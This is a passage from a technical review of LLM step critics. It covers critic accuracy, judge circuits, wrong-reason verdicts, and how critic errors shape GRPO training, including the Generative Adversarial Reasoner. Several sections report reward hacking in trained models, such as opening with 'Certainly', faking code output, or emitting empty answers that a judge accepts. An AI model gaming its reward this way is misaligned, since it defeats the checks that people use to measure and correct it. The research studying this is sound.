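Most of the 23 models did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 rose from 52.5 with the direct question to 62.8 with the list, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the list makes a critic inspect each step more closely, which helps strong models but can hurt those that judge steps poorly. They advise users to test both prompts on their own critic.

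The published averages contain enough information to recover the detection and acceptance rates behind them. If B is balanced accuracy and F is balanced F1, the two rates are B ± √(B² − BF). The table gives the results for six models, with the direct question first in each pair:

| Critic | First errors found | Sound solutions accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% → 68% | 79% → 86% | 69.7 → 75.7 |
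| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% → 51% | 52% → 81% | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40% → 42% | 52% → 90% | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% → 24% | 81% → 98% | 39.3 → 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 30% → 20% | 88% → 98% | 45.2 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% → 17% | 69% → 98% | 34.3 → 29.1 |

All six models accepted more sound solutions when they had to produce a list, but this leniency raised Gemini's score and lowered Seed-OSS's. Gemini had been rejecting nearly half of the sound solutions, so it had more room to improve. Seed-OSS already accepted most of them, so it gained little and lost a third of its correct detections.

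Gemini found no more errors than before, so closer inspection of each step does not explain its improvement well. Asking for the first error may instead suggest that there is one, while a list of yes/no questions may make "yes" a natural answer to each. The data can't show whether this is the cause. Because there were only 42 sound solutions, some of the smaller differences may also be run-to-run variation.

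### Separate circuits for judging and answering

When a critic's answer changes with the output format, its judgement may have changed, or it may have converted the same judgement badly into the required answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) examines the internals of five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, for evidence of either explanation.

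The tasks involved language and preferences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or which of two responses is better. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" to a yes-or-no question about whether they were similar.

A language model processes text through layers of small components that pass numbers to later ones. To find which components matter for a judgement, the researchers prepared pairs of prompts that differed in the quality being judged, then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the model's output. The connections that contribute most are together called a circuit.

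Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for giving a rating from 1 to 5 and another for choosing a label such as yes or no. The circuits overlapped in the middle and later layers. The researchers call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the parts specific to one format the Task Formatters. In Gemma-3-12B's circuits for grammaticality, for example, they examined 17 attention heads, components that carry information between words. Three served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only labels.

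Overlap alone does not show that the shared part carries the judgement, so they tried transplanting it. They recorded the activity of the shared components while a model gave a high rating, then inserted it into the same model while it worked on a label prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. If the shared part carries the judgement and the formatter can read it, the answer should become positive. This is how often it did:

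| Model | Sentence similarity | Logical entailment | Preference between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The transplant worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B and failed in most other cases. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. In the entailment task, they found that the transplanted signal was spread across the three competing labels and didn't raise any one clearly above the others. The failures could also mean that the supposedly shared activity differs between formats. They consider this less likely because nudging the same components along a single direction still changed the models' ratings.

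The account is therefore well supported for one small model and plausible for the others. If it holds more widely, comparing critics that use different output formats partly measures how well each model converts a judgement into an answer. Someone with access to a model's internals could also read the judgement directly. It is unknown whether any of this applies to critics of mathematical steps. The models in this study answered immediately, whereas a critic that reasons first can change its verdict as it writes.

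### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic can also locate an error without explaining it correctly. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that checked a solution to a problem about counting handshakes. It marked step 2 as wrong, as the human annotators had, so it would have received full credit on *ProcessBench*. But it got the graph theory behind the problem wrong, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes when the answer is 12.

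Tang and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which the critic must identify the first wrong step and write a correction that leads to the right answer. They did, however, accept a step next to the labelled one, because an error often spans two steps.

Scores fell despite that allowance. On the competition problems in *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5-72B's balanced F1 fell from 60.7 in the original benchmark to 50.9 under the stricter rules, and o1-mini's fell from 88.9 to 81.1. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the drop, but it is consistent with critics sometimes giving the correct label while misunderstanding the error.

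Requiring a correction also has weaknesses. A strong solver can ignore the flawed solution, work out the problem from the beginning and pass without understanding the mistake. A weaker one may explain the mistake correctly but fail because of an error in a later calculation. The test works best for problems with a definite final answer, since otherwise someone has to check the correction as well.

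Formal logic allows a more direct test, because a computer can determine exactly where a proof first breaks a rule. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models 300 short proofs in a simple logical language, half of them correct. Each model had to say whether a proof was correct and, if not, identify the first error and its type. The researchers scored the yes/no verdicts separately:

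| Model | Verdict right | Verdict and error right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

A correct proof needs no explanation, so the gap between the columns comes from the 150 flawed ones. o3 rightly rejected about 30 of these but misidentified the error, and GPT-4o did the same on about 84. Some of these mistakes are minor, such as finding the right line but calling a logical error a syntax error. The best recent models seldom made either kind of mistake, at least on proofs this short.

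The explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof and then, in the space for describing the error, worked through the proof again and concluded that it was correct. Grok-4 did the same on another proof, at a page's length. The required format put the verdict before the description, so the models could not change their verdicts after rechecking the proofs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou noticed that models' explanations tend to be long when they wrongly reject a sound proof. DeepSeek-V3 used 281 characters on average when it correctly described an error and 424 when it wrongly rejected a sound proof. For some models, an unusually long explanation could be an easily checked sign that the verdict is unreliable.

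Wrong reasons are also common when models judge ordinary answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. They split each explanation into separate points, had 19 models choose a response and list five reasons, and used another model to match those reasons with the experts' points. Their score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that a model also gave.

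In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the same response as the experts. The experts and o3 both identified that the other response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. o3-mini instead cited the chosen response's emoji and a heading stating that it kept to the limit, without checking whether it did. Of the experts' four points, o3 matched three and o3-mini matched none.

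Across the whole collection, the two models chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. That score probably understates how often their reasons were sound, because a model can give a valid reason that the experts didn't mention. The gap between two models with similar accuracy is more informative, since both were scored against the same expert reasons.

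Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real goals from its developers. Their results don't suggest such an intention, but they do show a risk in training a judge on its verdicts alone. Rationale consistency declined during that training, and one judge ended at 25%, compared with 37% for a judge rewarded only when both its verdict and its reasons matched the experts'.

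## What a critic's errors do to a model trained on its scores

When a critic's scores serve as a reward, the reasoner learns from the critic's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they follow a pattern the reasoner can learn.

### How GRPO uses the scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, trains a reasoner by comparing several of its answers to the same question. The reasoner writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The training software then converts each reward into an advantage:

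A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Finally, it adjusts the reasoner to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Clipping limits how much each update can change the reasoner.

Liu and colleagues add a critic's score to an outcome reward. An answer earns 1 if its final result matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, plus the share of its slices that the critic accepts. Both parts have equal weight. For an imaginary group of four answers, the calculation goes like this:

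| Final result | Slices accepted | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1.90 | +1.06 |
| Right | 80% | 1.80 | +0.91 |
| Wrong | 70% | 0.70 | −0.76 |
| Wrong | 40% | 0.40 | −1.21 |

With the outcome reward alone, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. The critic's scores distinguish slightly among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

A critic that accepts everything adds 1 to every reward. The group mean also rises by 1, so the advantages go back to +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reasoner learns nothing from the critic. The same happens with a critic that rejects everything. A critic's leniency or strictness affects training only if it differs between answers.

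### One wrong step against the noise

Suppose that a solution has 20 steps and that each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average step score of a sound solution then has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 0.067. One wrong step would lower a perfect critic's average by 0.05, but it lowers this critic's average by only 0.04, because the step's chance of acceptance falls from 90% to 10% rather than from 100% to zero. If the critic scores a sound solution and one with a single wrong step, the flawed solution scores higher 24% of the time and ties 19% of the time.

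For a critic with detection rate D and acceptance rate A, one wrong step among n lowers the expected average by (D + A − 1)/n. The quantity D + A − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that cannot tell right from wrong. Here is the calculation for 20-step solutions, using the step-level rates that Pandit and colleagues measured for GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B:

| Critic | J | Effect of one wrong step | Chance variation |
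|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 90% accurate | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B's scores vary less than GPT-5's but contain almost no information about wrong steps. False alarms also cluster in practice, so the table's figures for chance variation are probably too low.

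Training can average out much of this noise. Over about 23 independent pairs of solutions, the 90%-accurate critic's average difference of 0.04 would be twice its standard error. Noise has more effect on picking the best of several answers because, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out, training averages the rewards of a group, while selection takes the single highest score, where candidates are closest together.

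### When all the answers are right, or all wrong

If every answer in a group has the same outcome reward, only the critic's scores differ. With scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 1.00, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the advantages are 0, 0, −1.41 and +1.41. (Dividing by n − 1 in the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, gives ±1.22 instead of ±1.41.) In a 20-step solution, the verdict on one step changes the score by 0.05. One false alarm can therefore penalize a solution more than a wrong final answer does in a group where half the answers are right.

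The same critic scores have little effect in a group that contains both right and wrong answers. If the first two answers were right and the last two wrong, the advantages would be +1.00, +1.00, −1.10 and −0.90. The gap between the last two advantages would shrink from 2.83 to 0.20.

Liu and colleagues count it as a strength of their method that the reasoner can still learn which attempt had better reasoning when every answer is wrong. That is true if the critic's small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each reward as a true quality plus noise. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation helps when the rewards are reliable, but it magnifies the noise when the true qualities are close together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended requests with a reward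 model's scores. Leaving out the division raised its win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar problem with rewards averaged over people's votes. In what the paper treats as a worst case, a group with almost no variation, a single vote out of 40 could carry the same advantage as all 40. One training run with such rewards became unstable after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on length, trained normally.

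Among the variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal. DAPO would keep the group in the example, because the rewards in that group differ slightly.

### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for some of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. They used PPO, an older method that trains a separate value estimator, instead of GRPO. The model started at about 5% on a 500-problem test. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the problems. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

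Another experiment in the same paper makes this result less impressive. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it peaked at 70.2% before declining. Most of the improvement evidently didn't require correct feedback. Correct rewards raised the peak by another 5.6 points, and reversing 40% of them lost 3.8 of those points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated noise poorly.

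Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain mathematically why training can survive random errors. Let p be the share of wrong answers that a reasoner gives to a question. If a checker's errors are random, GRPO changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls, and given enough time it approaches zero. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, the reasoner gets worse. As long as J stays positive, random errors therefore affect the speed of learning but not its destination.

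Rejecting right answers can slow learning considerably. Late in training, p falls in proportion to 1/t² if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes about ten times as long, rather than about three times. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with artificial errors added to the rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted. Because training runs are finite, slower learning can also mean a lower final score. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the model scored about 15 or 16 at a J of 0.3, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

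Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran an experiment that is closer to averaging step verdicts. Each programming problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways and measured the best score on problems kept out of training:

| What they reversed together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
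|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a question | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer to a question | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing all the scores in a group of answers changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 30% of groups, 70% push in the right direction and 30% in the wrong one, which leaves 40% of the original signal on average. Qwen3-8B lost only about two points at that rate. Errors that differ between answers also scramble the order within a group, and they reduce performance more. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that these errors would only slow training.

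A noisy critic's step verdicts most resemble the case in the bottom row of the table, though one error among 20 steps changes the average much less than one error among three tests. Most of the comparisons also use only one or two training runs.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each one would pass. Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 before training. Training raised its score to 0.704 with the weaker, 4-billion-parameter judge and to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

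### Errors that the reasoner can learn to exploit

Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make this objection to Lv's design. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made up of the model's own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had found that the model improved a lot on such data, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, the trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They think the model was learning to repeat its existing mistakes. A critic that shares the reasoner's misconceptions could reinforce them in the same way.

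Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where software can check every answer, and built specific faults into the checker. Random errors and systematic rejection of right answers mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

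Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but it stopped improving early. In another version, the word was "python". The model began to write imitation computer code and invent the output, and its accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct checker.

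Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded behaviour appears before training and whether answers that show it tend to be better or worse than the rest. The checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how training will go. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly above or below the correct value. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

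A model trained on a prompted judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the judge tended to approve answers that began with stock phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Process reward models are vulnerable too. When one served as the reward for whole answers, a small model's score on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

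An outcome reward gives some protection. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the correct checker once every ten steps mostly fixed the early stop in learning, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Liu and colleagues include the true outcome in every reward, so in a group with both right and wrong answers, a wrong answer that the critic accepts can at best tie with a right answer that it rejects entirely. The outcome reward gives no protection in a group with only wrong answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that using a process reward model only for such groups avoided the exploitation seen when it supplied the whole reward.

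### Which step earned the credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a 20-step answer reaches the right result despite a false seventh step and earns an advantage of +1, the update makes the false step more likely, along with the 19 sound ones. The critic may have flagged step 7, but averaging its verdicts discards that information. The reasoner can still learn to avoid the step if answers containing it score lower over many groups, but this is slow and indirect.

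Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use a trained value estimator to assign credit within an answer. At each token, it predicts the final reward, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The advantage of a token is the change in this prediction that follows it, plus later changes with gradually decreasing weight. Here is a simplified example with three steps and a wrong final answer, in which each later change counts half as much as the one before:

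| Step | Prediction | Change | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a good approach | 0 → 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.15 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.6 → −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.50 |
| Gives the wrong answer | −0.8 → −1 (actual result) | −0.2 | −0.20 |

GRPO would penalize all three steps equally. In this example, the sign error gets most of the penalty and the good approach gets very little. S3AC's actual weights fall much more slowly, to about half over the length of a whole answer, so the penalties differ less between steps.

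This estimator is a critic only in the older sense of predicting reward, so a false step that the reasoner will probably correct may hardly change its prediction. It estimates the same kind of quantity that Du and colleagues measured by repeated sampling, but without the extra samples.

On a 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC averaged 80.5 over seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for an improved version of GRPO. Part of that gain came from a better choice of training questions, since S3AC scored 79.0 with randomly chosen ones. A 397-billion-parameter model, also trained on randomly chosen questions, improved from 85.1 to 87.3 over five benchmarks. The method takes 27% to 40% more time per training step, and Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat their runs to measure chance variation.

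### Why a fixed critic may go out of date

S3AC keeps training its value estimator as the reasoner changes, whereas a prompted critic stays the same. The prompted critic's detection rate can still fall, because training the reasoner removes the errors the critic catches and leaves those it misses. Suppose a reasoner makes 100 wrong steps and the critic catches 70 of them. If training eliminates nine tenths of the errors the critic catches and none of the others, 37 wrong steps remain, and the critic catches seven. Its detection rate has dropped from 70% to 19%, even though its verdict on any given step has not changed.

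The evidence for such a decline is suggestive. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked became stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but under 1% of those to the easiest quarter. That study tested the checker outside reinforcement learning, so it did not track one reasoner through training. Gupta and Joshi also cite a process reward model that became less accurate as training went on.

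Liu and colleagues got better results with a critic that they kept updating than with a fixed one, but updating does not always prevent exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe training that rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers. When a fixed copy of the model did the scoring, it could be exploited after about 100 steps. Scores from the model in training held up for all 150 steps of that experiment, but the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

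## The Generative Adversarial Reasoner: training critic and reasoner together

As training removes the errors that a fixed critic can detect, the critic catches fewer of them. Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University therefore update the critic while they train the reasoner. Their method, the Generative Adversarial Reasoner, first fine-tunes a critic on labelled pieces of reasoning, then trains the critic and the reasoner together with GRPO. The finished reasoner answers questions without the critic. Liu and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

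The name refers to generative adversarial networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator produced imitations of real data, such as images of handwritten digits, and a discriminator estimated the probability that a sample was real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In Liu and colleagues' method, the reasoner is the generator and the critic is the discriminator.

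The experiments used two pairs of models. In one, the reasoner is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the critic is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fills both roles, because it has no smaller version. "Distill" means that DeepSeek trained these models on text written by its much larger model, R1. The problems come from OpenR1-Math-220k, an open collection that includes R1's own reasoning traces.

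### From trace to verdicts

Liu and colleagues found that a critic was often unreliable when it judged a whole trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. Their software splits the trace at delimiters, such as line breaks and the words "Wait" and "Therefore", then merges neighbouring segments until a new idea clearly begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. A trace of 6,400 tokens yields about 20 or more slices.

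The length limit is a compromise. Very short slices often contain no visible error, so the critic learns little from them. Very long slices nearly always contain a flaw, so the critic rejects almost all of them and its verdicts hardly distinguish one slice from another.

The critic is prompted to judge whether the reasoning is reasonable, rigorous and accurate. It writes a brief analysis, then YES or NO, then a rationale. During training, Liu and colleagues cut off its output after 128 tokens, a limit meant to leave room for the analysis and verdict but not for a long rationale.

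One of the paper's examples uses "wise" numbers, those that equal a² − b² for positive integers a and b. In the slice being judged, the reasoner concludes that 2687 is the 2015th wise number, then proposes to check the count. The critic answers NO because the reasoner has not yet done the counting. The verdict is right, since the 2015th wise number is 2689. But the critic's rationale wrongly gives 1 as an example of a wise number, which would require b to be zero.

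In another example, the reasoner guesses at a pattern in a sequence and immediately gives counterexamples. The critic answers NO and calls the analysis superficial. A critic that looked only for uncorrected false claims might well have accepted this slice, but the prompt's standard is broader, so tentative exploration can count as poor reasoning. A reasoner trained on such verdicts has some incentive to explore less in writing.

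### Preparing the critic

The first stage teaches the critic the output format and gives it examples of sound and unsound slices. Liu and colleagues took a random 10% of the training set, cut R1's traces into slices, and had OpenAI's o4-mini label each slice yes or no with a short rationale. They then discarded slices with the more common label until the two labels were equally frequent, and fine-tuned the critic on the remaining slices.

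Balancing the labels stops the critic from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, but it can also make the critic reject too many sound slices. Suppose a feature is three times as common in unsound slices as in sound ones. In the balanced data, 75% of slices with that feature are unsound, but in traces where only 10% of all slices are unsound, the figure is 25%. A critic that learned from the balanced data would reject such a slice even though it is probably sound, unless later training corrected this.

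These are the procedure's only labels for whether a slice is sound, and they come from a prompted critic, o4-mini. The method therefore still depends on the kind of judge it is meant to improve on, though o4-mini is a much stronger model than the critic trained on its labels.

| | First stage | Joint stage |
|---|---|---|
| Models updated | Critic | Critic and reasoner |
| Training signal | o4-mini's labels | Rewards |
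| Training steps | 500 | 400 |
| Batch size | 128 | 192 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Both stages ran on eight H100 processors.

### The joint stage

For each batch of questions, the reasoner generates traces and answers. The software cuts the traces into slices and mixes them with an equal number of reference slices, and the critic judges them all. In the mathematics experiments, the reference slices presumably come from the R1 traces supplied with the problems, but Liu and colleagues confirm this source only for a separate programming experiment.

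The reasoner's reward is

R(reasoner) = λ₁ R(match) + λ₂ R(slice)

R(match) is the outcome reward (1 or 0), R(slice) is the share of the trace's slices that got a YES, and both weights are 1.

The critic's reward also has two parts:

R(critic) = λ₃ R(disc) + λ₄ R(align)

Here λ₃ is 1 and λ₄ is 0.5. The discriminator reward, R(disc), comes from generative adversarial networks. If M(x) is the critic's estimate of the probability that slice x is a reference slice, then

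R(disc) = mean of log M(x) over reference slices + mean of log(1 − M(x)) over the reasoner's slices

The critic's reward is higher when it gives high probabilities to reference slices and low ones to the reasoner's. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the critic is certain and always right.

The alignment reward, R(align), is the average agreement between the slice verdicts and the final answer. Liu and colleagues define it in words. For a trace of n slices it amounts to

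R(align) = (number of verdicts that match the final result) / n

where YES matches a right answer and NO matches a wrong one. They justify it with the hypothesis that right answers are more likely to rest on sound reasoning.

Neither formula includes a judgement of whether the slice is sound, so it is worth working out separately what each would lead the critic to do.

### The discriminator reward alone

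Take a slice that appears with frequency p_ref among the reference slices and p_gen among the reasoner's. Its contribution to the discriminator reward is

p_ref log M + p_gen log(1 − M)

The derivative with respect to M is p_ref/M − p_gen/(1 − M). Setting it to zero gives the ideal critic, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed:

M = p_ref / (p_ref + p_gen)

This ratio measures how typical a slice is of the reference compared with the reasoner. Truth enters only if true slices are more typical of the reference. Some invented frequencies make the difference clear:

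| Slice | Per 10,000 reference slices | Per 10,000 of the reasoner's | Ideal M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in the reference's usual wording | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Sound, by a shortcut the reasoner prefers | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| A mistake both make equally often | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| A mistake only the reasoner makes | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The ideal critic catches the last mistake, which is the reason to use this reward. If R1 makes fewer errors than the reasoner, many errors will be more common in the reasoner's slices, so learning to spot those slices will partly mean learning to spot errors. But the critic also penalizes the sound shortcut, and more heavily than the shared mistake. A reasoner that found better arguments than the reference would get low scores for them.

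As the reasoner comes to resemble the reference, p_gen approaches p_ref and the ideal M approaches 1/2 for every slice. The best possible discriminator reward is then −log 4, or about −1.39, which a critic can get by answering 1/2 every time without reading the slices. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted this result, a generator whose output nobody could tell from the data. But a critic meant to find faulty steps is no longer useful at that point if the reference contains faulty steps too. The models here may also start fairly close to that point, because DeepSeek had already trained the reasoner to imitate R1.

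Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, had this problem with a similar method. At first, their critic classified a single answer as coming from either an expert or the model being trained. They argue that such a critic can do no better than chance once the model is as good as the expert, and they observed a highly variable reward and unstable training. They changed the task so that the critic compares an expert answer with a model answer and can label them a tie. After about 150 training steps, it labeled roughly 70% of pairs a tie.

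Cai and colleagues also had to keep showing the critic old answers. Without them, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, apparently because the model returned to tricks the critic could no longer detect. Liu and colleagues train on single slices and describe neither safeguard. But Cai and colleagues had no answer key, while the Generative Adversarial Reasoner still has its match and alignment rewards when the discriminator reward stops being informative.

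A critic can also tell the two sources apart too easily. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a critic to distinguish real reasoning traces from generated ones, at first using a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts. It scored well on pairs it had not seen, but the generator could learn nothing from its verdicts. The team then made the critic at least as large as the generator. In Liu and colleagues' Qwen pair, the reasoner has almost five times as many parameters as the critic. Their critic learned to judge soundness from o4-mini and has a second reward, so it may not fail in the same way, but the discriminator reward itself does nothing to discourage shortcuts such as recognizing punctuation.

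### The alignment reward alone

Consider a trace of 20 slices, of which exactly one is unsound. The critic's alignment reward depends on how the trace ends:

| Critic | Slices judged correctly | Reward if the answer is wrong | Reward if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of soundness | 20 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Accepts everything | 19 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects everything | 1 of 20 | 1 | 0 |

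When the answer is wrong, a critic that rejects the one bad slice and accepts the other 19 gets almost no reward. To get the full reward, it must also reject the 19 good slices. When the answer is right, it gets the most reward by accepting the bad slice too. *ProcessBench* showed that traces with a right answer and a bad slice are common on hard problems.

The critic isn't told whether the final answer is right before it gives its verdict, so it has to predict this. Let q be the probability that a trace containing this slice ends in a right answer. A YES gets an average reward of q and a NO gets 1 − q, so the best verdict is YES if q is above one half and NO if it is below.

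The critic's forecast depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. Suppose every attempt at a problem opens with the same sound slice. The critic should output YES for that slice if the reasoner solves the problem in eight attempts out of ten, but NO for an equally sound opening to a harder problem that the reasoner solves in three out of ten. It should still output YES for a slice with a serious error that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60%, because success remains more likely than failure.

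Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved a closely related result in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained a model to score partial solutions, labelling every step 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score v that minimizes the squared error Σ(v − y)² is the average of the labels y. If a partial solution occurs in ten traces, three of them successful, the best score is 0.3. The alignment reward counts agreement instead of squared error, so its ideal verdict shows only whether the probability of a correct final answer is above or below one half.

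Yu and colleagues wanted to predict which partial solutions would succeed, so that they could decide which ones a model should continue. For that purpose, a promising step is more useful than one that is merely correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which assess whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will succeed. Training a critic on final answers pushes it towards predicting success.

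An imperfect critic may still learn to check steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a reward model only on whether solutions to grade-school math problems reached the right answer. The model's predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, a critic with limited ability might respond to the alignment reward by learning to check steps, because it cannot otherwise predict well whether the answer will be right.

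It is doubtful how far this applies to long traces on competition problems. Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing, partly because wrong steps seldom led to right answers on their problems. Their annotators also marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, which made the labels closer to a forecast than most step labels are. A solution that went wrong early therefore had nearly the same labels under both systems.

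The alignment reward could undermine one claimed advantage of the method, which is that the reasoner can learn from the critic even when all its answers to a question are wrong. If the reasoner almost never solves a problem, a critic that followed the alignment reward perfectly would label every slice of every attempt NO. The reasoner would then learn nothing from those attempts, so the advantage depends on the critic continuing to judge slices by something other than the chance of success.

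### Whether the two rewards correct each other

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment reward can be noisy because it depends on the final answer. They think this reward helps the critic separate correct from incorrect reasoning, while the discriminator reward stabilizes training by drawing the critic towards the reference. They call the two signals complementary, and their method worked better with both in ablation tests, which remove one part at a time.

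For slices written by the reasoner, the verdicts that each reward favours are as follows, assuming that the critic can recognize who wrote a slice and how the trace ended:

| The reasoner's slice | Discriminator reward | Alignment reward | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answer right | NO | YES | YES |
| Sound, answer wrong | NO | NO | YES |
| Unsound, answer right | NO | YES | NO |
| Unsound, answer wrong | NO | NO | NO |

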